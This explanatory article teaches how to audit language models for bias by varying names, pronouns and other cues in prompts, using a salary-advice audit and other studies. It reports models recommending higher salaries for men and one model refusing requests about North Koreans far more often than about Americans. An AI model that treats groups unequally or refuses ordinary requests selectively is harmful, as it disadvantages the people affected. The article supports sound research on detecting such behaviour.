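# Auditing language models for bias by varying prompts, and what it takes without programming

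## What does it mean to audit a language model by varying prompts?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and the text a user sends it is called a prompt. In a prompt-variation audit, researchers send a model prompts that differ only in chosen details and compare the answers. The details, such as a first name, a dialect or a pronoun, usually hint at who somebody is. Researchers want to find out whether the model gives different advice, scores or decisions to people who differ in race, sex or class but not in anything relevant to the request.

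An audit of hiring decisions might use a prompt that contains a job posting, a candidate's profile, and an instruction to reply "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The candidate is named Emily Walsh in one prompt and Lakisha Washington in another, and every other word is the same. The two prompts form a matched pair, and the name is the cue, the detail that signals a group to the model. Suppose the model replies "yes" for Emily and "no" for Lakisha.

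That result shows little more than that the output differed between these two prompts on this occasion. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran almost exactly this test on fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 percent of pairs. In 953 pairs only the white-sounding name got a "yes", and in 443 only the Black-sounding name did. Someone who tried a single pair would most likely have seen no difference. Someone who happened on an unequal pair would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing the Black candidate come out ahead, even though the model's overall "yes" rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-sounding names.

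Even a gap across thousands of pairs does not show what caused it, because the two versions may differ in more than the identity being tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate salaries for the same work record under two identities, for instance Mrs. Emily Walker and Mr. Ryan Allen. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, estimated $899 more on average for the male version across 2,484 résumés. But the versions also differed in a few descriptive words ("understanding" for her, "technical" for him). When the researchers tested the two differences separately on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns alone did not detectably raise this model's estimate, while the male-coded wording raised it by about 1 percent. In three other models, the name, title and pronouns did have an effect of their own, a difference between models that an auditor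 would have missed by looking only at the combined gap.

### From employers to search engines

The method is much older than language models. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces it to the civil rights movement, when investigators sent pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike, apart from race or sex, to apply for the same job or home. But the testers in a pair never matched in everything an employer might notice, they knew what the study was for and could act accordingly, and they cost so much that samples stayed small. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan listed these objections in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) and avoided them by sending written applications instead of people. Researchers in Britain had used this approach, which economists call a correspondence study, since at least 1970.

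Between July 2001 and May 2002, researchers sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical and similar jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names according to the birth records, because many people did not identify them as such.

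Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent, a ratio of 1.5. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names. When the results are counted by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling no one back, while 8.4 percent favored white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favored Black-sounding names. The combined results clearly show discrimination, but four résumés are hardly enough to show that any one employer discriminated.

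Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had measured callbacks, not job offers, and that a name can signal more than race. An employer might read "Latoya" as a sign of a poor background. They checked this against the education of mothers who had given their babies each name, and found no sign that names from less educated families received fewer callbacks. The basic finding has held up. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers, and in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) they report that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, with large differences between companies.

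Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, applied the method to software after a search for her own name brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), she searched 2,184 full names on google.com and reuters.com and recorded the advertisements that Google's system placed beside the results. She concentrated on Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60 percent of the company's advertisements for Black-associated names and 48 percent of those for white-associated names. On google.com, 92 percent of its advertisements for Black-associated names and 80 percent of those for white-associated names suggested an arrest, though the second figure is based on only 66 advertisements. Some individual names did not fit the pattern, such as "Dustin", a mostly white name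 for which "arrest" advertisements appeared 81 percent of the time on reuters.com.

Sweeney could not establish why the ads differed. The advertiser might have supplied different wording for different names, though it denied this. Or Google's system, which learned to show whichever wording drew the most clicks, might have reproduced a pattern in what users clicked. Someone who audits a commercial language model from outside can similarly show that its outputs differ, but usually cannot determine what caused the difference.

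Language models are easier to audit than employers in one respect. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to use different résumés and rely on random assignment to even them out. Separate requests to a model normally share no memory, so an auditor can send identical text as often as the budget allows. Audits of models have still produced conflicting results. In its review of earlier work, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites both audits that found Black women worst served and a replication, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons held up.

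### Templates, versions and chance

An audit of a language model starts from a prompt template, a fixed text with slots such as {name} or {job}. A condition is one value or combination of values placed in those slots, so 40 names and two jobs make 80 conditions. Salinas and colleagues filled 42 templates with 40 names and sent each prompt 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

Auditors usually have too many prompts to type into a chat window, so they use an API, the interface through which a program sends prompts and receives replies. An API usually also lets them fix settings that a chat window hides, including the exact model version. This matters because companies often revise and withdraw models. Keita and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o-mini for part of their study so that the model could not change during it, and they had to leave GPT-3.5 out of a follow-up experiment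 because it was no longer available. Results can also differ between versions. In a test by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed a gap too small to tell from zero.

The same version can also answer the same prompt differently. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one.

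Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent. At temperature 1, two identical prompts will get different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 69 and 31 percent, and the disagreement falls only to about 43 percent. An auditor who sends each name once at temperature 1 would therefore get different answers for Emily and Lakisha in nearly half of all trials, even if the name had no effect.

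Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation by making the software pick the likeliest word. Gao and colleagues used this setting and describe the decisions as deterministic, which is probably too strong. Keita and colleagues warn that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs, and Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found in *BiAxisBias* that three identical calls did not all give the same answer in 6.3 percent of cases across eight models. The setting can also hide an effect. If a change of name lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 60 percent, the answer at temperature 0 is "yes" both times and the audit records no difference. Auditors can instead send each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, but this costs more.

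### Bias and inconsistency

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups where the group should not matter. Whether the group should matter is a judgement that the data cannot settle. For example, it may be right for a medical model to give different advice to men and women. Salinas and colleagues relate this to American law, which separates disparate treatment (treating people differently because of race or sex) from disparate impact (a practice that does not mention race but falls harder on one group without good reason). An audit that varies names identifies the effect of the names, so on their reading it bears on disparate impact, and somebody still has to judge whether the difference is justified. They note that some legal scholars disagree.

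A model is inconsistent when its answers change with wording, language or repetition even though the substance of the request stays the same. Gan and colleagues asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed across the five wordings in 17.1 percent of cases. Part of that is instability unrelated to wording, since answers changed in 6.3 percent of cases when the models received the same prompt three times, compared with 10.5 percent for three different wordings.

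A model can be biased, inconsistent, or both. If it recommends $100,000 for Greg and $95,000 for Jamal every time, in every phrasing, it is consistent but biased. A model whose recommendations for both men scatter between $80,000 and $120,000, with the same average, is unbiased but too inconsistent to be useful to either of them. In a small sample, the second model can easily show a gap between the two men by chance, which an auditor could mistake for bias.

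Real audits encounter inconsistent scores. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares how models rate texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. In repeated scoring, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a consistency between 0.05 and 0.27, where 1 is perfect. The paper warns that the dialect gaps measured for that model may partly reflect this instability. Bias can also be inconsistent, because a model may favour one group in one language and not in another. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) therefore puts the same scenarios to eleven models in English and Mandarin and correlates the gaps.

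### Benchmarks and adversarial tests

An audit compares a model's answer to one version of a prompt with its answer to another, so it can detect unequal treatment without anyone knowing the right answer. A benchmark, by contrast, is a set of questions with an answer key. BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, asks about people in short scenes. When a scene doesn't contain enough information to answer, the right response is that nobody can tell, and a model that names the stereotyped person is marked wrong. Many requests have no answer key. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, for example, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT recommend the opening offer in a salary negotiation, for which there is no correct figure. Because an audit only compares answers with each other, a model that gives everybody equally bad advice will pass.

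Other benchmarks measure associations, for example whether a model rates a stereotyped sentence as likelier than its opposite. A model with strong associations may still decide fairly. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. When a prompt forced the models to guess at status, seven of the eight rated the elite surnames significantly higher, Gemini 3.6 Flash by 62 points out of 100. When the same surnames appeared on otherwise identical applications, their effect on the scores was close to zero for most models, including Gemini. With only eight models, the link between association and decision remains uncertain, but an association score is a poor substitute for testing the decision itself.

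In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, the tester tries to provoke harmful output by any trick that works, and a single success counts as a finding. An audit, by contrast, uses requests that an ordinary user might make and measures a rate, so the auditor must also count the unremarkable answers. Indirect cues help auditors get answers to count. Salinas and colleagues used names partly because GPT-4 often produced a refusal instead of an answer when a prompt stated a person's race outright.

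### The practical problem

Anyone can make a matched pair without technical training by writing a request and changing the name in it, and Sweeney ran 1,373 of her searches by hand. Larger audits have usually required code. The race test by Gao and colleagues took 48,048 prompts per model. At one prompt a minute, a person with a chat window would need about 800 hours for a single model, and would then have to extract the answers, match them up and test whether the gap exceeds chance. Researchers write a program to do this. A housing adviser or a nurse may have a much better idea than researchers of which requests to test and which details to vary, but many of them cannot write that program.

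## How is such an audit built and run?

The salary audit by Geiger and colleagues is a good example to follow from start to finish because they published almost everything needed to repeat it, including the wording of the prompts and the cost. They ran it in June 2024 and published it in PLOS ONE in February 2025. The four versions of ChatGPT they tested are long out of date, and so are the results, but researchers still design audits in much the same way.

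### The question and the template

Several of the researchers had recently graduated and were looking for work when the press was reporting that young people used ChatGPT to negotiate their pay. People in the United States still send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages about pay a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work*.

Geiger and colleagues deliberately chose a question with no correct answer. An auditor can check a model's figure for the average wage in an occupation against official statistics, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 comes close to them. An opening offer can't be checked this way because it also depends on how hard the person wants to push. Unequal treatment may also show up most in questions like this. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues gave several 2024 models a multiple-choice test and told them to answer as a woman,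 a refugee, a Hispanic person and so on. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between scores showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 111 of 400 when a user with one of these identities asked what salary to request.

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an employer's opening offer while varying the candidate's name. Geiger and colleagues later varied the candidate's pronouns, university and major instead, and added a second template in which the employee asks the question.

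In the employee's template, the writer is a recent graduate whom Google is hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "Program Manager II". The writer has "a bachelor's degree in {major} from {school}" and two years of relevant internships, and adds "My pronouns are {pronouns}." The job is on a project that needs expertise in {major}. The writer asks what the opening offer should be, requests a specific annual base salary "formatted as $XXX,XXX", and ends with "Reply only with the opening offer, do not discuss why." In the employer's template, a hiring manager describes the same candidate and asks the same thing, but the pronoun appears at the start of a sentence, as in "She has a bachelor's degree".

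Slots can introduce unintended differences. If the researchers had put "They" in front of "has a bachelor's degree", only one group of prompts would have contained a grammatical error. The control prompts in the preprint avoid this by putting the pronoun and its verb in one slot, so that "She has" can become "They have".

A harder problem is that {major} appears twice, once for the degree and once for the project, so each graduate joins a project that needs expertise in their own field. If a model recommends less for a literature graduate, the difference may be due to the project rather than the degree. Holding the project constant would have separated the two, but it would also have produced odd prompts in which Google hires a literature graduate for their expertise in computer science.

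The auditor also chooses the words outside the slots. Sorokovikova and colleagues set their salary question in Denver because they considered Bay Area technology salaries unrepresentative. Geiger and colleagues' results apply to one job at one company in one region.

### Crossing the conditions

The researchers combined every value of each detail with every value of the others, which is called crossing.

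| Detail | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | he, she, they, none | 4 |
| University | 41 real, 4 fictional, 4 fraudulent, none | 50 |
| Major | 17 real, 1 invented, none | 19 |
| Voice | employee, employer | 2 |

That gives 4 × 50 × 19 × 2 = 7,600 different prompts. They sent each one 13 times to each version, which makes 98,800 answers per version and 395,200 in all.

In the crossed design, each pronoun appears with 950 combinations of university and major in each voice, so a difference between "he" and "she" is an average over 950 otherwise identical pairs of graduates. Varying one detail at a time, for example by changing only the pronouns of a computer science graduate from UCLA, would have taken far fewer prompts, but a gap found that way might exist only for that major and university. Crossing also makes it possible to check whether details interact, for instance whether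 a model marks women down only in male-dominated majors. Geiger and colleagues published charts of such combinations but left the analysis to future work.

The drawback is that each added attribute multiplies the number of prompts. Adding ten first names to this design would have meant 76,000 prompts and nearly a million answers per version. Crossing also creates candidates who could not exist. Haskell Indian Nations University offers four undergraduate majors, only two of which were in the audit, yet the prompts include Haskell graduates in every subject. The models recommended ordinary salaries for these candidates. If a model had recommended $0 because Haskell doesn't offer the degree, Haskell's average would have fallen sharply for a reason unrelated to the salaries the model recommends for real Haskell graduates.

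### Control prompts and invented universities

The "none" conditions are controls that leave the detail out of the prompt. The researchers had to rewrite the sentences around each missing detail, since an empty slot would have left "a bachelor's degree in from Harvard". To leave out pronouns, they dropped the whole sentence from the employee's prompt and wrote "The candidate" in the employer's.

A control shows where a difference comes from. Suppose a model recommends $5,000 more for Harvard graduates than for graduates of a state university. Naming Harvard might raise the figure, naming the state university might lower it, or both might happen. Telling these apart requires a control prompt that names no university.

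On the employee's prompt, stating any pronouns affected the recommendations of the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 several times as much as whether the pronoun was "he" or "she". The model recommended $783 more on average for "he" than for "she". Compared with a control prompt that had no pronoun sentence, it recommended $3,118 more for "he", $2,335 more for "she" and $3,936 more for "they". An auditor who compared only men and women would have missed the effect of stating pronouns, and one who compared only "she" with the control might have reported a bias in favor of women.

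However, leaving out a detail can also remove other information from the prompt. The control prompt for major also drops the phrase about the project's required expertise, so the two prompts describe slightly different jobs.

The invented universities test whether a model is responding to what it has learned about an institution or only to the presence of a name. Naming Southeastern Midland State University, which does not exist, lowered the recommended salary by an average of $1,400 compared with naming no university. That is about as much as naming the University of Massachusetts-Boston ($1,336 lower) or the University of Maryland-Baltimore County ($1,417 lower). The models may treat any unfamiliar public university this way, so the figures for the two real universities are not enough to show that the models had learned something unfavorable about either one.

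The other fictional and fraudulent institutions test whether a model's recommendation responds to something that should matter. Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, raised the recommendation by $1,397 on average, slightly more than Northwestern University did. The fraudulent institutions were diploma mills, businesses that sell worthless degrees. One of them, Cambridge State University, which Louisiana shut down in 1998, raised the average by $801, perhaps because its name resembles the University of Cambridge's. The other three lowered GPT-4o's recommendation by $3,592 to $4,484, less than the $5,135 reduction for the University of Phoenix-Online, a real institution.

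### Sending the prompts

The researchers wrote Python programs to fill in the templates and submitted the prompts through OpenAI's batch API, which accepts a large file of requests and returns the answers later. The run took 24 hours and cost $107.60, or about one dollar for every 3,700 answers.

They specified exact model versions, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". This matters because the ChatGPT website could change versions without the user asking. At the time, someone with a free account could send GPT-4o about ten messages every three hours, after which the site switched to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. On the employee's prompt, that version recommended $30,426 less on average. An auditor who typed ten "he" prompts into the website and then ten "she" prompts would have found a gender gap of roughly $30,000, nearly all of it caused by the switch.

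Running all the prompts within a day limits the risk that a model changes partway through. Shuffling their order means any change will affect all the groups about equally.

Repeating each prompt evens out the differences between its answers. Thirteen answers per prompt are few for comparing two particular graduates, and Sorokovikova and colleagues collected 30. For a broad comparison between pronouns, averaging over the 950 combinations already removes much of the chance variation. Geiger and colleagues' article does not give the temperature, so someone repeating the audit could not tell from the article alone how much variation to expect.

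### Turning replies into numbers

Because the prompts ask for only a dollar figure, a program can read the 395,200 answers. Three of the versions almost always complied. The oldest, GPT-3.5 from June 2023, often did not, and 64 percent of its replies to employees were longer than about 100 characters, often with advice to research the market.

The researchers used a program to find the dollar amounts in each reply. If a reply contained several, the program averaged them, so a recommended range of $90,000 to $110,000 became $100,000. If a reply contained none, the researchers counted it as a refusal and left it out of the salary comparisons.

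Averaging the two ends of a salary range discards its width. A model that suggests $95,000 to $105,000 to one person and $70,000 to $130,000 to another has given them different advice, but both ranges become $100,000. There is evidence that this can hide a difference in the advice men and women receive. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four newer models for a target salary and a range, and all four recommended wider ranges to men. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average range spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

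The rule can also give a wrong figure when a reply contains an amount that isn't a salary. A recommendation of $120,000 plus a $20,000 signing bonus would be recorded as $70,000. Ranges were the most common reason for multiple amounts, and the problem would mostly affect the one wordy version. Still, it is a good reason to read a sample of long replies before trusting a program's output.

Excluding refusals is harmless if they are rare or fall evenly across the groups. The three later versions refused 7 of 296,400 prompts, so their refusals cannot have affected the results. The oldest version refused 1,386 employee prompts, or 2.8 percent, and the published table does not break these down by pronoun. If all of them had come from one pronoun condition, that condition would have lost 11 percent of its answers. If the lost answers would have been $10,000 below the rest, excluding them would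 have raised the condition's average by about $1,100, more than the gap between "he" and "she" in that version. This is an extreme case and nothing suggests that it happened, but counting refusals separately for each group would rule it out. A model that refuses one group more often is also treating that group differently, even if its answers are equal.

A forced format also has less obvious drawbacks. The models tended to recommend salaries in steps of $5,000, so the median, the middle answer when they are sorted, either stays the same or jumps. For GPT-4o on the employee's prompt, the median was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", although the averages differed by only $809. In other comparisons, the medians were identical although the averages differed. The researchers therefore reported both.

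The bigger drawback of recording only a number is that it leaves out everything else. Born and colleagues began with 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice and counted what the replies told people to ask for. Advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement. The researchers then used these replies to build a list of 25 employment terms and had four models rank the list 80,000 times. This is a good order to work in, because they found out what the models say before deciding what to count.

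### What the audit found

The gaps between pronouns were much smaller than those between voices and between versions. The table shows average differences in dollars. A negative number in the second or third column means the model recommended more for "she".

| Version | "He" minus "she", employee's prompt | "He" minus "she", employer's prompt | Employee's prompt minus employer's | Employee's prompt, compared with the oldest version |
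|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 847 | 331 | 4,321 | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 783 | −339 | 13,369 | +3,602 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1,324 | 132 | 22,907 | +13,939 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 809 | −551 | 22,357 | +34,028 |

When employees stated their pronouns, all four versions recommended more for "he" than for "she", by around 1 percent of the salary. When an employer asked, two versions recommended more for men and two recommended more for women, but none of these gaps was statistically significant by the researchers' unusually strict test. Under the ordinary 5 percent threshold, even after their correction for making 48 comparisons, two of the four gaps would have been significant, and both favored women. So the audit supports the claim that these versions recommended slightly more to men who stated their pronouns, but not a general claim that ChatGPT recommended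 higher salaries for men.

It is unclear why the two voices differ. A sentence that announces someone's pronouns draws more attention to gender than a passing "she" does, which may explain the difference. In their presentation slides, Geiger and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's system replaced gendered pronouns before the model processed the prompt but left the pronoun-sharing sentence unchanged. They could not check this from outside.

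It seems reasonable for a model to recommend a higher figure to an employee than to an employer, since they are on opposite sides of the negotiation. It is harder to defend how heavily the gap between the two figures depended on the model version. If both sides had consulted the oldest version, they would have started about $4,300 apart on average, but an employee using GPT-4o and an employer using the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 would have started about $43,800 apart.

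The article's discussion gives the average increase from the oldest version to GPT-4o as $20,197, but its table of comparisons gives $34,028. The preprint's figures for individual universities match the table. A mistake like this is easy to make in a large audit, and readers can catch it only because the researchers published the detailed results.

To estimate the effects of universities and majors, the researchers used a linear regression, which treats each recommendation as a sum:

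salary = baseline + effect of voice + effect of pronouns + effect of university + effect of major

The method uses no university and no major as the baseline and finds the effects that together come closest to the actual answers. Across the four versions, computer science added an average of $5,991 and history subtracted $12,558. Harvard added $7,100, and the University of Phoenix-Online subtracted $4,465. The invented major, Xyzzy, subtracted $2,030, less than economics, business or nursing did.

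This equation only adds effects together, so it cannot show whether a university helps in one major and hurts in another. It accounted for 76 percent of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's answers but only 40 percent for the oldest version. The rest comes from combinations of details, chance and, for the oldest version, possibly the way the program read its long replies.

Some university results also reversed between versions. Historically Black universities mostly fared badly in both versions of GPT-3.5, but several had a small advantage in GPT-4 Turbo. Naming Salish Kootenai College, a tribal college in Montana, lowered the recommendation by $4,701 in the oldest version but by only $288 in GPT-4 Turbo.

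Later audits still find differences by gender, but their size varies greatly by model. Born and colleagues signaled gender with first names and pronouns. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 all recommended higher targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. These gaps are larger than those in the 2024 audit, but the jobs, cues and wording also changed, so they do not show that models have become more biased. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had several older models act as a hiring manager. Most set lower pay for women on average, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not.

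### Why the researchers certified nothing

Geiger and colleagues do not declare any of the four versions biased or unbiased, because they tested only one narrow scenario and thought that even a subtle change in the prompt might alter the results. They say they would not have certified the models as fair if they had found no gaps, either. They compare their audit to research on how alcohol affects life expectancy, which adds to a larger body of evidence, and contrast it with a clinical trial used to approve a drug.

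They also doubt that data alone could settle the matter. Most people would agree that pronouns should not affect a salary, but there is no such agreement about whether Harvard graduates should ask for more than state university graduates for the same job, or how much more. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits that try to establish "matters of fact" from audits that raise "matters of concern" for the public to examine and dispute. The salary audit is of the second kind.

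This caution is right about ChatGPT in general, but it somewhat understates what the audit showed. The audit provides strong evidence that GPT-4o gave higher figures to "he" than to "she" on one prompt in June 2024. It is uncertain whether the same holds for other prompts, jobs or versions of the model. The researchers therefore recommend that anyone planning to use a model for such decisions assume it is biased and audit it with prompts from their own setting.

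### Steps for a new audit

Suppose a housing adviser wants to know whether chatbots give different advice to tenants who pay with a housing voucher.

1. Write the question as a real tenant would type it, for example "What monthly rent should I offer for a two-bedroom apartment listed at $1,800?" A question that the model could answer by looking up a fact is less likely to reveal a difference.

2. Decide in advance which differences would be a problem. The adviser might think that a voucher should not change the offer but that the size of the household could. Born and colleagues registered their predictions before their main experiment, which prevents researchers from searching the results for any gap and then presenting it as the one they expected.

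3. List the details to vary and add controls. Payment could be wages, a voucher, an invented benefit or not mentioned. The household could be one adult, an adult with two children or not mentioned. With a tenant's and a landlord's version, that makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 prompts. Twenty repetitions on two models would produce 960 answers, which would have cost about 26 cents at the average price Geiger and colleagues paid.

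4. Fill in the template and read the results side by side. Each pair should differ only in the intended detail, and every sentence should be one that somebody might plausibly write.

5. Try a few prompts with no restriction on the answer. If the model tells voucher holders to expect rejection and tells other tenants to bargain, a single dollar figure will miss the most important difference. The adviser can then add a fixed format, or a list of points to count, that captures it.

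6. Choose exact model versions and send the prompts in random order over a short period, each in a new conversation. Born and colleagues recorded the model identifiers, the dates, the system and sampling settings, the number of repetitions and their treatment of refusals and unusable answers. Anyone who wants to repeat an audit needs all of these.

7. Keep every reply in full and write down the rules for turning replies into numbers. Check a sample by hand, particularly the longest ones, and count refusals separately for each group.

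8. Compare the gap between vouchers and wages with the variation among answers to identical prompts, and then with the gaps between models and between the tenant's and landlord's versions. A $20 gap means little if the same prompt produces answers $100 apart and there are only a few of them.

9. Report the result for the prompts, models and dates tested, and publish the prompts and replies so that someone else can find the mistakes.

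## How are answers scored, and when is a difference real?

Before comparing groups, an auditor has to turn each reply into a number or a category. Yes-or-no replies and ratings from 1 to 5 are as easy to score as the dollar figures in the salary audit.

Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format can change its answer. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to three small open models as multiple choice, as rating scales and as open questions. One passage describes a boy who is scared of failing math and a girl who finds it too easy. Asked who was bad at math, Google's Gemma 3 12B picked "Undetermined" from a list, but answered "The boy" in its own words. It gave the lowest possible rating to the statement that the boy was bad at math. Across all the questions, changing the format changed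 the bias scores and reversed some rankings. An audit that forces models to answer with a number therefore supports claims only about answers given that way. People who use chatbots mostly get paragraphs, which are much harder to score.

### Scoring free text

The simplest method is a keyword rule, such as counting a reply as a refusal if it contains "I can't". Anyone can check such a rule, but it fails in ways that are hard to foresee. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", which a rule that matches "sorry" would count as a refusal.

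In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) nearly missed their main finding because of an apostrophe. They asked three small models what to do about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for instance whether to help them with housing. Only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused any requests. The researchers identified refusals by searching for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but 20 of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts had a curly one. Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones if those 20 are counted as refusals, but only 1.15 times as often if they are counted as answers.

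A trained classifier, a model that has learned from labeled examples to sort text into categories, handles variation in wording better than a list of phrases does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the human verdict on whether a reply was a refusal 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for phrase matching. But a classifier detects only the kind of content it was trained to recognize. Kashif and colleagues also ran Llama's 91 refusals through toxic-bert, a classifier trained on abusive comments, and it flagged none of them because a polite refusal isn't abusive. It would also miss polite advice that was worse for one group. HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, flagged all 91, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary.

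Human coders can notice condescension or a missing piece of advice that a preset list would miss, but they are slow and they disagree with each other. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same replies independently and report how often they agree. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, report 83.8 percent agreement on the kinds of choices their models made. If a reply repeats the name or another cue, the coders' own expectations may create a gap between groups unless someone blanks out the cue first.

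Raw agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 replies as condescending, but only 5 of those are the same replies. They agree on 90 of the 100. Two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on about 82, so the coders have done only a little better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

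Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. When almost all replies fall into one category, a few disagreements can change κ a lot, and *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in longer conversations, warns that κ can be unreliable in such cases. Reporting both κ and the raw agreement therefore makes sense.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers according to written instructions. Many auditors now use one because it can apply a subtle definition to far more text than people could read.

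Judges are usually consistent, but consistency is weak evidence that they are right. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers, for about 541,000 judgments in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun. But Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 62 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Rerunning that judge would not have revealed this bias. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias, and none of the 21 judges favored longer answers to any real extent, although older models often did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did find a bias toward certain styles of formatting, ranging from slight to severe.

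In an audit, scoring errors are most worrying when they differ between the groups. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave judges the same professionally translated material in 23 languages. Average scores differed by up to about half a point on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom. With a judge like this, an audit would show a model giving better advice in Hindi than in French even if the advice were identical.

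Judges may also treat some kinds of bias as less serious than people do. In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful 1,580 associations were, such as one between Jewish characters and financial jobs. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62. On average, the models rated stereotypes about age, religion and income as less harmful than the people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points out of 5, and a panel from another country might have disagreed with the models about other stereotypes. Some disagreement is also unavoidable when the quality being scored is vaguely defined. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's ratings of helpfulness correlated with the average human rating at only 0.42, but individual people agreed with each other even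 less.

A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect that a model refuses prompts about one group more often than another. Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. When Kashif and colleagues gave the refusals to four LLM judges, two flagged most of them as biased, but those two also flagged most ordinary answers. The other two rated nearly all the refusals as unbiased, which is reasonable for any single polite refusal. Including the refusals therefore made the model look fairer. One judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 6.2 times as often as answers about Americans, and the ratio fell to 4.9 once refusals were included. A better judge wouldn't solve this, because the disparity is visible only when replies are compared. This is another reason to count refusals separately for each group. It may also help to count answers that open with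 a disclaimer, which were more common for Americans in a companion set of questions.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even a judge that treats both groups alike distorts the gap between them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that catches 90 percent of the replies it should flag (its sensitivity) and clears 70 percent of the rest (its specificity). Suppose a model really discourages 30 percent of one group from applying for a job and 20 percent of another. The judge will flag 48 percent and 42 percent, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula recovers the true rates:

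true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

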